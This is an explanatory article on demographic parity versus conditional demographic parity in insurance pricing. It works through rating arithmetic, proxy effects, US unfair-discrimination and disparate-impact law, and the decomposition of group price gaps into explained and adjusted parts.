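# Demographic parity and conditional demographic parity in insurance pricing: adjusting group price gaps for legitimate risk factors

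## How insurers set premiums and why group averages differ

Demographic parity and conditional demographic parity are two statistical standards for judging whether prices treat groups fairly. Demographic parity compares what whole groups pay, such as Black drivers and white drivers. Conditional demographic parity compares only people who match on an approved list of risk factors, such as driving record, so price differences explained by those factors do not violate it. Both standards are clearly relevant to insurance, because insurers routinely charge customers different prices and justify the differences by risk. How well risk justifies those differences depends on how an insurer sets its prices.

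### From rating factors to a premium

A premium is the price an insurer charges for a policy. The insurer sets it before knowing what claims the policyholder will make, so it has to estimate their cost. The main estimate is the expected loss, which is the average claims cost the insurer predicts for a policyholder.

*Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, calculates the expected loss by multiplying how often claims occur by how much the average claim costs. Suppose an insurer covers 2 million cars for a year and receives 100,000 claims costing $300 million in total. That is 5 claims per 100 cars at an average of $3,000 each, so the average loss is $150 per car. The premium must also cover claims handling, commissions, overheads and taxes, plus a profit. If the average premium is $200, 75 cents of each premium dollar pays for losses.

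Few insurers would charge every driver that same $200. Insurers usually sort customers by rating factors, the characteristics used to calculate the price, such as where the car is kept, the driver's record and the type of vehicle. The insurer uses past claims to estimate a multiplier for each level of each factor, often with a regression model that handles all the factors at once. It then sets a base rate for a reference customer and applies each customer's multipliers to it.

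Take a base rate of $400, of which $300 is expected loss. A driver lives in a territory with a multiplier of 1.20, has an accident on record (1.50) and owns a car that is cheap to repair (0.90). The premium is

$400 × 1.20 × 1.50 × 0.90 = $648,

and the same multipliers turn the $300 into an expected loss of $486. A neighbour with the same car and a clean record pays $432, so the accident costs this driver $216 a year. In a territory with a multiplier of 1.00 the same accident would cost $180. Multiplication has this effect throughout a rating plan: a group that lives mostly in expensive territories pays more for every other surcharge too. Real plans have many more factors and often add a flat fee, but the structure is similar.

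### Actuarial fairness and protected attributes

The traditional standard for an insurance price is actuarial fairness, the principle that price should follow expected loss. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, define the actuarially fair premium as the best prediction of a customer's claims cost given the customer's characteristics, or E[*Y* | *X* = *x*], where *Y* is the claims cost and *X* the rating factors. An insurer that charges everyone this amount collects premiums equal to its expected claims, before expenses and profit. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, explain that under this principle each group should cover its own claims, with no group subsidising another.

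The actuarially fair premium depends on what the insurer knows. If the insurer learns that a customer smokes, its best prediction of that customer's claims changes, and so does the fair premium. If race or sex improves the prediction, actuarial fairness is a reason to use it.

The objection to doing so comes from law. The law restricts treating people differently based on certain characteristics, called protected attributes, and the list varies from place to place. European Union law bars insurers from pricing on sex, which many other jurisdictions allow. Côté and colleagues also give race in Texas, religion in California and credit score in Ontario as examples. The US Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, according to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

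An insurer's simplest response is to leave the protected attribute out of the formula. This stops the insurer from charging two otherwise identical customers different prices because of their sex, but the average premiums for men and women can still differ. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) shows why with an invented health insurance portfolio. The table gives claims, years of cover and the resulting claim rate.

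| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 in 133 (0.241) | 4 in 24 (0.167) | 36 in 157 (0.229) |
| Non-smokers | 28 in 131 (0.214) | 48 in 301 (0.159) | 76 in 432 (0.176) |

An insurer that ignores sex sets premiums using the right-hand column. If every claim costs $1,000, it charges smokers $229 and non-smokers $176, leaving expenses aside. Because about half of the women smoke but only 7 percent of the men do, women pay $203 on average and men pay $180.

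Most of the $23 comes from the difference in claims between women and men, not from smoking. Smokers pay 30 percent more than non-smokers, but they claim only 13 percent more often among women and about 5 percent more often among men. The surcharge is larger than these differences because 85 percent of the smokers are women, and women in this portfolio claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. Since the calculation leaves out sex, the smoking multiplier picks up part of the difference between the sexes.

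Lindholm and colleagues remove this effect by changing the weights. For each smoking status, they average the women's and men's rates using the sex mix of the whole portfolio, whereas the ordinary calculation uses the sex mix of smokers or of non-smokers. Smokers then pay about $200 and non-smokers $184, and the average gap between women and men shrinks to $7. So about $16 of the original $23 gap arose because smoking status stood in for sex. The insurer must know its customers' sex to make this correction, even though the rule is meant to keep sex out of pricing.

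### Three sources of a price gap

The remaining $7 in the smoking example comes from a difference in measured risk. Women in the portfolio smoke more, and smokers of either sex claim more, so women's average price is higher. Such a gap appears whenever groups differ in the factors that predict losses. Measured risk can differ from actual risk because insurers rely on records. Côté and colleagues raise the possibility that police enforce traffic rules more strictly in some neighbourhoods, so that drivers there collect more violations for the same driving.

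The $16 comes from a proxy, a variable that carries information about a protected attribute because the two are correlated. Proxy discrimination is pricing in which a permitted variable serves partly as a stand-in for a protected attribute. In the clearest cases the variable serves only as a stand-in, as in Lindholm and colleagues' example of a customer's native language, which in some countries reveals race almost perfectly and has little direct bearing on claims. Diabetes is a harder case because it predicts health costs directly but is also more common in some ethnic groups. A health insurer that uses it picks up both a real risk and some information about ethnicity. For this reason, Côté and colleagues prefer to speak of proxy effects, which depend on how a model uses a variable, rather than sort variables into proxies and non-proxies. Removing every variable that correlates with race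 would leave an insurer with very few variables for setting prices.

How much of a real gap comes from proxies has to be measured from data. Côté and colleagues studied about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017, using high credit risk as the protected attribute because credit scores are correlated with income and race. They measured the distance between the premium distributions of the high-risk and low-risk credit groups, where zero means identical distributions. With credit risk in the formula, the distance was 117. Removing it reduced the distance to 63, and also removing the proxy effects of the other 16 variables reduced it only to 50. So in this portfolio, most of the gap that remained after credit risk was removed came from differences in permitted factors. Driving experience, the most important of these, correlates strongly with credit score.

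The proxy effects were small overall but large for a few people, a pattern that an average over a whole group can hide. Among drivers with very little experience and no property insurance, who made up less than 2 percent of the portfolio, the median overcharge was 70 Canadian dollars, compared with average losses of 540 dollars. Most other customers got a small discount.

A price gap can also come from pricing that does not follow expected loss. Expenses are one of the more innocent causes. A policy sold through an agent on commission may cost more to sell than one sold directly, which raises the average premium for a group that uses agents more. Discounts for new customers and caps on price increases at renewal can also create gaps between groups.

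Using willingness to pay to set premiums is more contentious. Under price optimization, an insurer estimates how customers will react to a price change and adjusts its cost-based prices, charging more where customers are unlikely to leave. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, examined this practice in its *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015). Critics told the regulators that the people least likely to shop around often have low incomes, and that two drivers with the same risk could pay different prices.

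The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, replied that in one common form of the practice, the insurer adjusts the multipliers for whole classes of customer, so everyone with the same risk profile still pays the same. That answers the complaint about individuals, but average prices can still move further apart between groups. If an insurer raises the multiplier for a class because its members rarely switch, and one racial group is overrepresented in that class, the price gap between racial groups widens with no change in anyone's expected loss.

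### Unfair discrimination and disparate impact

US insurance law has long prohibited "unfair discrimination", a phrase with a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. Almost every state requires that rates for personal insurance not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under the NAIC's model law, unfair discrimination exists where "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses", with an allowance for practical limitations. The Maine Legislature adopted this wording. The North Carolina General Assembly spelled out that, as a consequence, two customers with the same expected losses may pay different premiums if the expenses of insuring them differ.

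The offence is charging different prices for equal risk, after accounting for expenses. Several states acted against price optimization on that basis. According to *Price Optimization*, an account of the dispute by the consumer group United Policyholders, Pennsylvania prohibited the practice and reminded insurers that customers with identical risk profiles must pay the same premium. The standard is nearly universal, but when the NAIC wrote its paper, Illinois applied it only to workers' compensation and medical liability insurance, not to car insurance.

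This definition does not mention race or sex. Separate provisions restrict their use. Under this definition, an insurer that charged everyone the same price despite large differences in risk could be accused of unfair discrimination, because its prices would not reflect those differences.

Disparate impact is a different doctrine that comes from civil rights law. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, summarise it as the principle that a neutral policy can be discriminatory if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even when nobody used the protected attribute. Under HUD's 2013 housing rule, a plaintiff must first show that a practice causes a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve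 that interest.

Pricing can raise a problem under one of the two standards but not the other. Suppose an insurer prices accurately on driving record and one racial group pays more as a result. The prices are not unfairly discriminatory in the traditional sense, because they track expected losses, but a court applying disparate impact would want the insurer to justify them. Now suppose the insurer overcharges loyal customers by 10 percent, and loyal customers are equally common in every racial group. The overcharge is unfairly discriminatory in the traditional sense but has no disparate impact by race.

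Insurers have opposed applying disparate impact to their business. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, challenged HUD's disparate impact rule in court soon after it appeared, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026). In 2015 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that plaintiffs may bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal its rule and leave the standard to the courts. The repeal was still a proposal in April, when Lehman (2026) discussed it in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. The Act covers housing, so it can apply to home insurance but not car insurance. Colorado has gone further, with a newer statute requiring insurers to show that their pricing does not discriminate against protected groups.

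A regulator who wants to enforce a requirement like that starts with a raw difference in prices. The average premium was 35 percent higher in zip codes with mostly non-white residents, and measured risk was 12 percent higher, among the 2017 Illinois car insurance quotes that Huang and Hooker analysed. The regulator has to decide which part of such a gap the insurer must justify, and whether higher expected losses are enough to justify it when the factors that predict them also correlate with race.

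## The two criteria and how adjustment divides a price gap

Demographic parity requires an insurer to remove the whole price gap between groups. Conditional demographic parity lets the insurer keep the part explained by legitimate factors, which are the risk factors that count as acceptable reasons for a price difference under the chosen test.

In the definitions, P is the premium, A is the protected attribute and X is the set of legitimate factors. X can include fewer factors than the insurer uses to set premiums. For example, an insurer might price on territory, driving record and credit history, while only driving record counts as legitimate in the test.

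### Demographic parity

Demographic parity holds when the premium is statistically independent of the protected attribute, written P ⊥ A. For two groups a and b, this means

Pr(P ≤ t | A = a) = Pr(P ≤ t | A = b) for every amount t.

This means that the share of people paying at or below any given amount, such as $500 or $1,000, is the same in both groups. Knowing what someone pays then gives no clue to which group they belong to. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses an equivalent condition, that the two groups' premiums match at every quantile, including the median and the 90th percentile.

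For a yes-or-no decision such as a loan application, the criterion reduces to equal approval rates (*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, 2026). Prices are more complicated because two groups can pay the same on average while one has many more very high premiums. Some work on insurance, including *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026), compares only the averages, a weaker requirement.

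The definition of demographic parity does not include expected losses, so whether an insurer satisfies it depends on who its customers are as well as on how it prices. If young drivers are equally common among an insurer's male and female customers, the insurer can charge young drivers more without creating a price gap between men and women. The same surcharge violates demographic parity at a competitor whose young customers are mostly men. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) describes two such companies, one of which must stop using a factor that the other may keep, and concludes that the criterion may be too restrictive for insurance.

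The definition also doesn't specify who within each group pays which price. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, give the example of an organisation that carefully selects qualified people from one group and picks people at random from the other. It satisfies the criterion as long as it selects the same share of each group. Similarly, an insurer could price group b according to risk and assign the same set of premiums at random in group a. Demographic parity would hold exactly, even though careful drivers in group a would have good reason to complain.

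A more ordinary way to satisfy demographic parity is to charge everyone the same. Boonen and colleagues point to private health insurance in Ireland, where everyone in a plan pays the same premium regardless of health. Average spending can still differ between groups if they choose different plans.

### Conditional demographic parity

Conditional demographic parity applies the same requirement separately to people with the same legitimate factors. In symbols, P ⊥ A | X, or

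Pr(P ≤ t | X = x, A = a) = Pr(P ≤ t | X = x, A = b)

for every amount t and every combination of factors x that occurs in both groups.

If X consists of driving record and vehicle type, the criterion compares, for example, Black and white drivers who all have clean records and small cars. These drivers may still pay different prices, perhaps because they live in different places. The criterion requires only that the distribution of prices be the same for the Black drivers as for the white drivers. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) points out that the formula works with any choice of X, so it cannot justify that choice.

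The idea entered computer science through work on data mining. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, objected to earlier methods that forced a model to accept equal shares of men and women. In one standard income dataset, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, so a model that assigned both sexes the same average income would pay men less than women for the same hours. The researchers proposed dividing the gap into a part explained by factors such as working hours and a "bad" part, which a model should remove. Their later paper, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013), developed the method further and called the second part "illegal discrimination". Žliobaitė's 2015 survey of fairness measures separated absolute measures from conditional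 ones, which take legitimate explanations into account, according to *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020).

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) credited this earlier work and called the criterion conditional statistical parity. They studied decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. If the number of prior convictions is the legitimate factor, the criterion requires courts to detain equal shares of Black and white defendants with the same number of convictions.

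They also proved that, among all the rules that satisfy the criterion, the one that best balances preventing violent crime against the costs of detention uses a separate risk threshold for each combination of race and legitimate factors. So the best rule has to take race into account. This difficulty arises because a court usually knows more about defendants than the legitimate factors and wants to use that information to prevent violent crime. Similarly, if an insurer prices on information outside X that correlates with race, it may need data on race to cancel out the resulting gap.

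*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) gives the general definition, which covers prices as well as yes-or-no decisions. Its example is a woman at a consulting firm who complains that the firm treats her worse than men in the same position. By choosing that comparison, she implicitly accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more than junior staff. Similarly, putting a factor into X means that the test no longer counts price differences that follow from that factor as violations of parity.

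Ritov and colleagues tested the criterion on car insurance quotes collected by the news organisation ProPublica. Every quote was for the same imaginary 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and a Toyota Camry, and only her zip code changed. X was the average claims cost per insured car in the zip code, and A was the percentage of minority residents. In California, the quotes of seven of the nine insurers depended on the minority percentage even after accounting for risk. They found no such evidence for the other two, Berkshire Hathaway and Mercury.

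The results for one company, Progressive, depended on how the researchers defined the groups. They found a clear violation when they treated the minority percentage as a continuous number. They found none when they divided zip codes into two groups at 20 percent minority residents, but the violation reappeared when they divided them at 50 percent. Dividing zip codes into two groups hides any price differences within each group.

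Matching whole distributions can also require odd pricing. Ritov and colleagues tried to correct the property damage premiums of another insurer, Garrison, assuming, unrealistically, that it insured the same number of cars in every zip code. After accounting for risk, white customers paid an average of $1.54 less than predicted, and everyone else paid an average of $1.65 more. Premiums also varied slightly more among minority customers. To equalise the averages and the spreads, they shifted costs between zip codes and added a random amount to premiums.

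### From no legitimate factors to all of them

How strict conditional demographic parity is depends on how many factors X contains. If X is empty, everyone counts as comparable and the criterion becomes demographic parity, as both Boonen et al. and Huang and Hooker note.

At the other extreme, X contains every variable in the insurer's pricing formula. If the formula leaves out the protected attribute, so that P = f(X), everyone with the same factors x pays f(x), whichever group they belong to. The insurer then satisfies conditional demographic parity however the formula works and however large the raw gap is. At this extreme the criterion amounts to what Boonen and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, which means not using the protected attribute.

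The health insurance portfolio invented by Lindholm and colleagues shows how little such a test can detect. About $16 of the $23 price gap between women and men arose because smoking status served as a proxy for sex. But male and female smokers pay the same price, as do male and female non-smokers. If smoking status is a legitimate factor, the adjusted gap is therefore zero, and the test treats the full $23 as explained.

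Ritov and colleagues call the criterion vacuous when X includes proxies for the protected attribute, such as zip codes in a segregated city. An even closer proxy can leave nobody to compare. The income dataset that Žliobaitė and colleagues used has a family relationship variable whose values include "husband" and "wife". Treating it as a legitimate factor explains much of the income gap between men and women, but mainly because these values record sex. Few, if any, women are listed as "husband", so the men in that category have almost no women to be compared with.

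Between the two extremes, adding a factor to X does not always shrink the adjusted gap and can reverse it. In 1973 the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. When researchers compared men and women applying to the same departments, they found a small bias in favour of women. The overall gap had favoured men because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

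### Splitting the raw gap

The raw gap is the difference between two groups' average premiums. It can arise because the groups differ in legitimate risk factors, because they pay different prices when those factors are the same, or for both reasons. Simple algebra separates the two causes.

Let p_a(x) be the share of group a with legitimate factors x, and let m_a(x) be the average premium those people pay. Define p_b(x) and m_b(x) in the same way for group b. Each group's average premium is the sum of its prices weighted by its shares, so

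raw gap = Σ p_a(x) m_a(x) − Σ p_b(x) m_b(x),

where the sums run over every value of x.

Suppose first that people with the same legitimate factors pay the same on average in both groups. Then m_a(x) and m_b(x) are the same number, m(x), and the formula simplifies to

raw gap = Σ m(x) [p_a(x) − p_b(x)].

The whole gap now comes from differences in the mix of risks. It vanishes if the two groups have the same mix, since every bracket is then zero. It also vanishes if m(x) is the same for every x, because the differences in shares always sum to zero. With three or more risk classes, the terms can also cancel by coincidence. Suppose three classes pay $400, $600 and $800. If half of group a is in the $400 class and half in the $800 class, while everyone in group b is in the $600 class, both groups pay $600 on average.

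In the general case, the two groups may also pay different prices at the same x. The trick is to ask what group a would pay on average if its members kept their own risk factors but paid group b's prices. That amount is Σ p_a(x) m_b(x). Subtracting it from the raw gap and adding it back gives

raw gap = Σ m_b(x) [p_a(x) − p_b(x)] + Σ p_a(x) [m_a(x) − m_b(x)].

The sum on the left is the explained part, which comes from differences between the two groups in their mix of legitimate factors. The sum on the right is the adjusted gap, which is how much more members of group a pay, on average, than members of group b with the same factors.

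Suppose an insurer has two risk classes, and class is the only legitimate factor. In group a, 30 percent of people are low risk and 70 percent are high risk. In group b, the shares are reversed. Low-risk people in group b pay $400 and high-risk people pay $800, so the group's average price is $520. The table shows three ways of pricing group a.

| Group a's prices | Low risk | High risk | Group a's average | Raw gap | Explained part | Adjusted gap |
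|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as group b | $400 | $800 | $680 | $160 | $160 | $0 |
| $40 higher | $440 | $840 | $720 | $200 | $160 | $40 |
| $160 lower | $240 | $640 | $520 | $0 | $160 | −$160 |

The explained part is $160 in every row because group b's prices and each group's mix of risks never change. The share of high-risk members is 40 percentage points higher in group a, and group b's price is $400 higher for a high-risk member than for a low-risk one.

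The extra $40 in the middle row could arise even if the insurer never uses the protected attribute. Suppose it charges $100 more in the city than in the suburbs, so that low-risk customers pay $490 instead of $390 and high-risk customers pay $890 instead of $790. If half of each risk class in group a lives in the city but only a tenth of each class in group b does, group a pays $440 and $840 on average, while group b pays $400 and $800. Adding territory to X would move the $40 into the explained part and reduce the adjusted gap to zero without changing anyone's premium.

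When the price difference varies from class to class, the split depends on how the differences are weighted. Suppose group a pays the same as group b for low risk but $900 instead of $800 for high risk. The raw gap is $230. Because 70 percent of group a is high risk, its members pay $70 more on average than equal-risk members of group b, so the adjusted gap is $70 and the explained part is $160. An analyst could instead weight the price differences by group b's mix, in which only 30 percent are high risk. The adjusted gap is then $30, the average extra amount group b would pay at group a's prices, and the explained part is $200. Both calculations are correct, so anyone reporting an adjusted gap needs to say which weights they used.

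Žliobaitė and colleagues faced a similar choice in an invented example about university admissions. Of 1,000 women, 800 apply to medicine and 200 to computer science, while 1,000 men do the reverse. The university admits these shares of applicants:

| | Women | Men | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15% | 25% | 17% |
| Computer science | 35% | 45% | 43% |
| Both programmes | 19% | 41% | 30% |

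The raw gap is 22 percentage points. To find the explained part, the researchers applied the same acceptance rate to men and women in each programme. They used the midpoint between the two sexes' rates, which was 20 percent for medicine and 40 percent for computer science. At those rates the university would have admitted 24 percent of the women and 36 percent of the men, so 12 points of the gap are explained and the remaining 10 are bias.

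Using the rates for all applicants instead would raise the explained part to 15.6 points and leave 6.4 unexplained. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this option because the overall rates contain the bias. Medicine looks more selective than it should, partly because most of its applicants are women and the university is biased against women. The smoking surcharge in the health insurance example was too large for much the same reason.

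Analysts can divide a price gap in real data the same way, but they usually use a regression because there are too many combinations of factors to compare directly. In the Illinois car insurance quotes, average premiums were $482 in zip codes with mostly non-white residents and $356 elsewhere, a raw gap of $126. Huang and Hooker adjusted for two legitimate factors, the average claims cost in the zip code and whether it was in Chicago. The adjusted gaps they report for 34 insurers average about $84, so the two factors explain roughly a third of the raw gap.

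### Why neither criterion implies the other

An insurer can satisfy conditional demographic parity and still violate demographic parity. This happens in the example when low-risk members of both groups pay $400 and high-risk members of both groups pay $800. Group a still pays $160 more on average because more of its members are high risk.

Equal average prices can also hide a gap between people with the same risk. If members of group a pay $240 or $640, depending on their risk, both groups pay $520 on average. Yet each member of group a pays $160 less than a member of group b with the same risk. The averages match because this discount exactly offsets group a's riskier mix of members.

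This pricing satisfies only the version of demographic parity that compares averages. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) distinguishes that version from the strong form, under which the whole distribution of prices must match. The distributions differ in this example because nobody in group b pays $240. The insurer could satisfy the strong form as well by ranking people by risk within their own group, then charging the safest 70 percent of each group $400 and the riskiest 30 percent $800. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a method of this kind, which converts risk scores into percentiles within each racial group.

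The two groups now have identical price distributions, so demographic parity holds in full. Prices in group b stay at $400 for low-risk members and $800 for high-risk members. But only 30 percent of group a is low risk, so the insurer has to give the $400 price to many high-risk people in that group too. Conditional demographic parity fails by a wide margin, because high-risk members pay about $571 on average in group a and $800 in group b.

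Ritov and colleagues conclude that the two criteria are "generally incomparable", although they consider it rare for differences to cancel out exactly. Differences can partly cancel without such a coincidence, and the raw gap can then have the opposite sign to the gap between people with the same risk. If group a pays $350 and $750, its average is $630, which is $110 more than group b's. Group a looks overcharged on average, but each of its members pays $50 less than a member of group b with the same risk. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. Žliobaitė and colleagues produced the same reversal in simulated admissions data. When very few women applied to the more competitive programme, women had the higher overall admission rate even though the simulated university was biased against them.

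If the groups have the same mix of legitimate factors, an insurer that satisfies conditional demographic parity also satisfies demographic parity. When the mixes differ, satisfying both is much harder. With only two risk classes, an insurer can do so only if low-risk and high-risk people face the same distribution of premiums. The insurer in the example could meet both criteria by charging everyone $600, but it would then no longer be pricing by risk class.

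## Whether prices should be equal before or after adjustment for risk

An insurer that prices by risk can rarely satisfy both demographic parity and conditional demographic parity, so regulators have to decide whether to object to every price gap between groups or only to gaps that legitimate factors don't explain.

### The case for equal prices overall

Part of the case for demographic parity is that people cannot easily go without insurance. Nearly every US state requires drivers to carry liability cover, and mortgage lenders usually require homeowners to insure their houses. Someone who needs a car to get to work has to pay the premium, whatever it is. If one racial group pays more on average, its premiums are just as hard to afford even if its claims also cost more.

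This is a better argument for affordable insurance than for equal averages. Demographic parity doesn't guarantee affordability, since it would hold even if every group paid an average of $3,000 a year. It can also lower prices for both rich and poor members of a high-priced group, so a subsidy based on income would target poor people more precisely.

Another argument appeals to solidarity. In *Fairness and Risk*, Baumann and Loi (2023) distinguish three kinds of solidarity in insurance. Under chance solidarity, people who face the same risk share the cost of bad luck, as they do in every insurance pool. Under risk solidarity, low-risk people also subsidise high-risk people, and under income solidarity, better-off people subsidise poorer ones. When groups differ in average risk, demographic parity requires risk solidarity.

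Supporters of parity can accept that it makes low-risk people subsidise high-risk ones and still defend the subsidy, because people don't choose some risks, such as hereditary disease. Baumann and Loi agree that if people should pay only for risks they are responsible for, there should sometimes be such subsidies. Many countries subsidise health care this way, either through taxes or by making everyone buy a basic policy at a uniform price. The European Union's ban on pricing by sex has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because a man and a woman who match on every other factor pay the same even if their expected losses differ.

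The argument from past injustice is more specific to groups. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, reject parity as a general requirement but give a good example of the problem parity is meant to address. Devices in cars can record night-time driving, which may help an insurer predict claims. But race can also affect whether people drive at night, partly because of past restrictions on jobs and housing. An insurer that prices night driving accurately may then charge people extra for a disadvantage that discrimination created.

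This argument does not settle who should pay. Under demographic parity, the insurer's other customers pay, though they may have had no part in the injustice and may not be well off themselves. A government could instead spread the cost across all taxpayers.

### Cross-subsidy and adverse selection

Suppose the $400 and $800 prices in the earlier example match what low-risk and high-risk people cost to insure. If groups a and b, which are 70 and 30 percent high risk, are the same size, the insurer can break even and satisfy demographic parity by charging everyone $600. Each low-risk person would then pay $200 toward the cost of insuring high-risk people.

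On average, members of group a then pay $80 less than they cost to insure, and members of group b pay $80 more. But every low-risk customer pays $200 too much, including the 30 percent of group a who are low risk. The high-risk members of group b get a $200 discount, although parity was meant to help group a. A subsidy between groups is therefore poorly targeted when each group contains a mix of risks.

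Low-risk customers also have a reason to leave. If half of them do, the average cost of the remaining customers rises from $600 to $667. The insurer then has to raise its price, which drives more low-risk customers away, and it may end up with only high-risk customers, who cost $800 on average. Economists call this adverse selection. Baumann and Loi conclude that an insurer in a competitive market cannot commit to a uniform price on its own. The state would have to make low-risk people buy insurance at that price. They consider this justified in some cases, such as health care, but not in general.

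The objection is weaker for car insurance, since the law already makes most drivers buy it. Drivers can still change insurers, so a parity rule would have to apply to the whole market. Even a market-wide rule might not be enough if regulators tested each company separately. An insurer that attracted only low-risk customers from both groups could charge everyone $400 and satisfy parity, leaving its competitors with the high-risk customers.

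### How the result depends on an insurer's customers

The Lindholm group's criticism of demographic parity centers on this same dependence on who buys a policy. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* illustrates the problem with a model of two rating factors, X₁ and X₂. A customer's expected loss depends only on X₁, while X₂ affects how widely claims vary around it. The protected attribute adds no information about claims once the insurer knows both factors. Pricing by X₁ is therefore accurate and involves no proxy discrimination.

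Suppose two companies both charge according to X₁. Because their customers differ, X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute at Company 1 and zero at Company 2. Company 2 satisfies demographic parity and Company 1 violates it, even though any given customer would pay the same at either one.

Company 1 could satisfy parity without charging everyone the same price, contrary to what the four researchers conclude. It could charge according to X₁ minus one-ninth of X₂. X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute and X₂ has a correlation of 0.9, so the correlations cancel (0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0). Because all the variables in the model follow a joint normal distribution, a price with zero correlation is also independent of the attribute. This price would still capture almost 99 percent of the variation in expected losses.

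Company 1 would therefore lose very little accuracy under parity. However, its price would be hard to defend to customers because it would depend partly on a factor that does not affect their expected losses. Company 2 would need no such correction. Lindholm and colleagues argue more broadly in their later paper that each insurer would have to treat the same rating factors differently, which would be difficult to explain and perhaps impossible to regulate.

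They also show that cancellation can hide proxy discrimination. In another invented portfolio, the most accurate price is 2X₁ − 3A, where A is the protected attribute. If the insurer leaves out A, its most accurate price becomes X₁ − X₂. X₂ has no effect of its own on expected losses and enters the price only because it helps to predict A. Yet the price is independent of A, so it satisfies demographic parity, and a regulator who checked only for parity would not notice that X₂ is purely a proxy.

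Regulators could base the correction on the whole market instead of each company's customers. Lindholm and colleagues accept that this would produce parity across the market, but individual insurers could still fail the parity test. Supporters of parity might also argue that an insurer's mix of customers should matter because customers pay the prices insurers actually charge. That argument is reasonable if the concern is how much a group pays in total, but it does little to help decide whether a particular company has priced unfairly.

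### Using group membership to remove the gap

Insurers can also reach parity by adjusting rating factors or prices separately for each group. Lindholm and colleagues use an invented health insurance portfolio in which half the customers are women. The average age is 35 for women and 45 for men. Expected costs rise by one unit with each year of age. Women aged 20 to 40 cost an extra 20 units because of possible pregnancy, and men cost 10 units less at every age.

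To remove the price gap, the insurer adds five years to every woman's age and subtracts five from every man's. Both groups then have the same distribution of adjusted ages, centred on 40, so any price that depends only on adjusted age satisfies parity. A 35-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man both count as 40 and pay the same. But if a woman and a man are both 40, the insurer treats her as 45 and him as 35, so they generally pay different prices solely because of their sex.

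This is the direct discrimination that a ban on pricing by sex is supposed to prevent. The researchers allow an exception when the adjusted factor is meaningful in itself. For example, the same waist-to-hip ratio can indicate different health risks in men and women, so it may make sense to interpret it differently for each sex. An adjustment that only evens out one insurer's customer mix has no such medical basis.

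Adjusting the final prices also ignores the reasons for each person's expected cost. In the same portfolio, a woman of 30 and a woman of 50 both have expected costs of 50 units, but the younger woman's cost is partly due to possible pregnancy and the older woman's is due only to age. A method that uses only the price gives them the same discount, even if the purpose was to spread the cost of pregnancy.

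Some methods need the protected attribute only while the insurer is building its price list. A decision tree, for example, sorts customers into risk classes with a series of yes-or-no questions. The insurer can restrict the tree to questions that keep the same proportion of men and women in every class. Everyone in a class pays the same, so premiums are statistically independent of sex, and the insurer does not have to ask about it when quoting. However, the insurer has to reject questions that separate high and low risks well if they also separate men from women. The balance also disappears if the customer mix changes.

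Despite its objections, the Lindholm group still wants insurers to consider group averages. In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) keep a measure of demographic unfairness because the idea is easy to explain and politically important. The measure divides the variance of the groups' average prices by the variance of all prices, so it is zero when the averages are equal. When everyone in the two-class example pays $400 or $800 according to risk, the measure is 0.16, so differences between the group averages account for 16 percent of the variance in price.

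### Conditional parity as a middle position

Conditional demographic parity lets insurers charge for some risks without accepting every gap that a pricing formula produces. How much money it moves between customers depends on which factors count as legitimate. The earlier insurer charges $100 more in the city, where half of group a but only a tenth of group b lives. Suppose that city customers also cost $100 more to insure, and that risk class is a legitimate factor but territory is not. The table compares three price lists that bring in the same total premium if the groups are the same size.

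| | Full risk pricing | One price per risk class | One price for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, suburbs | $390 | $412 | $620 |
| Low risk, city | $490 | $412 | $620 |
| High risk, suburbs | $790 | $828 | $620 |
| High risk, city | $890 | $828 | $620 |
| Raw gap | $200 | $166 | $0 |
| Adjusted gap | $40 | $0 | $0 |

The middle column satisfies conditional demographic parity. Low-risk people in the suburbs pay $22 more than under full risk pricing, rather than $230 more under a uniform price, so they have much less reason to leave. The insurer can also keep rewarding whatever makes someone low risk. But the raw gap falls by only $34, which someone who objects to the gap itself will not consider much of an improvement.

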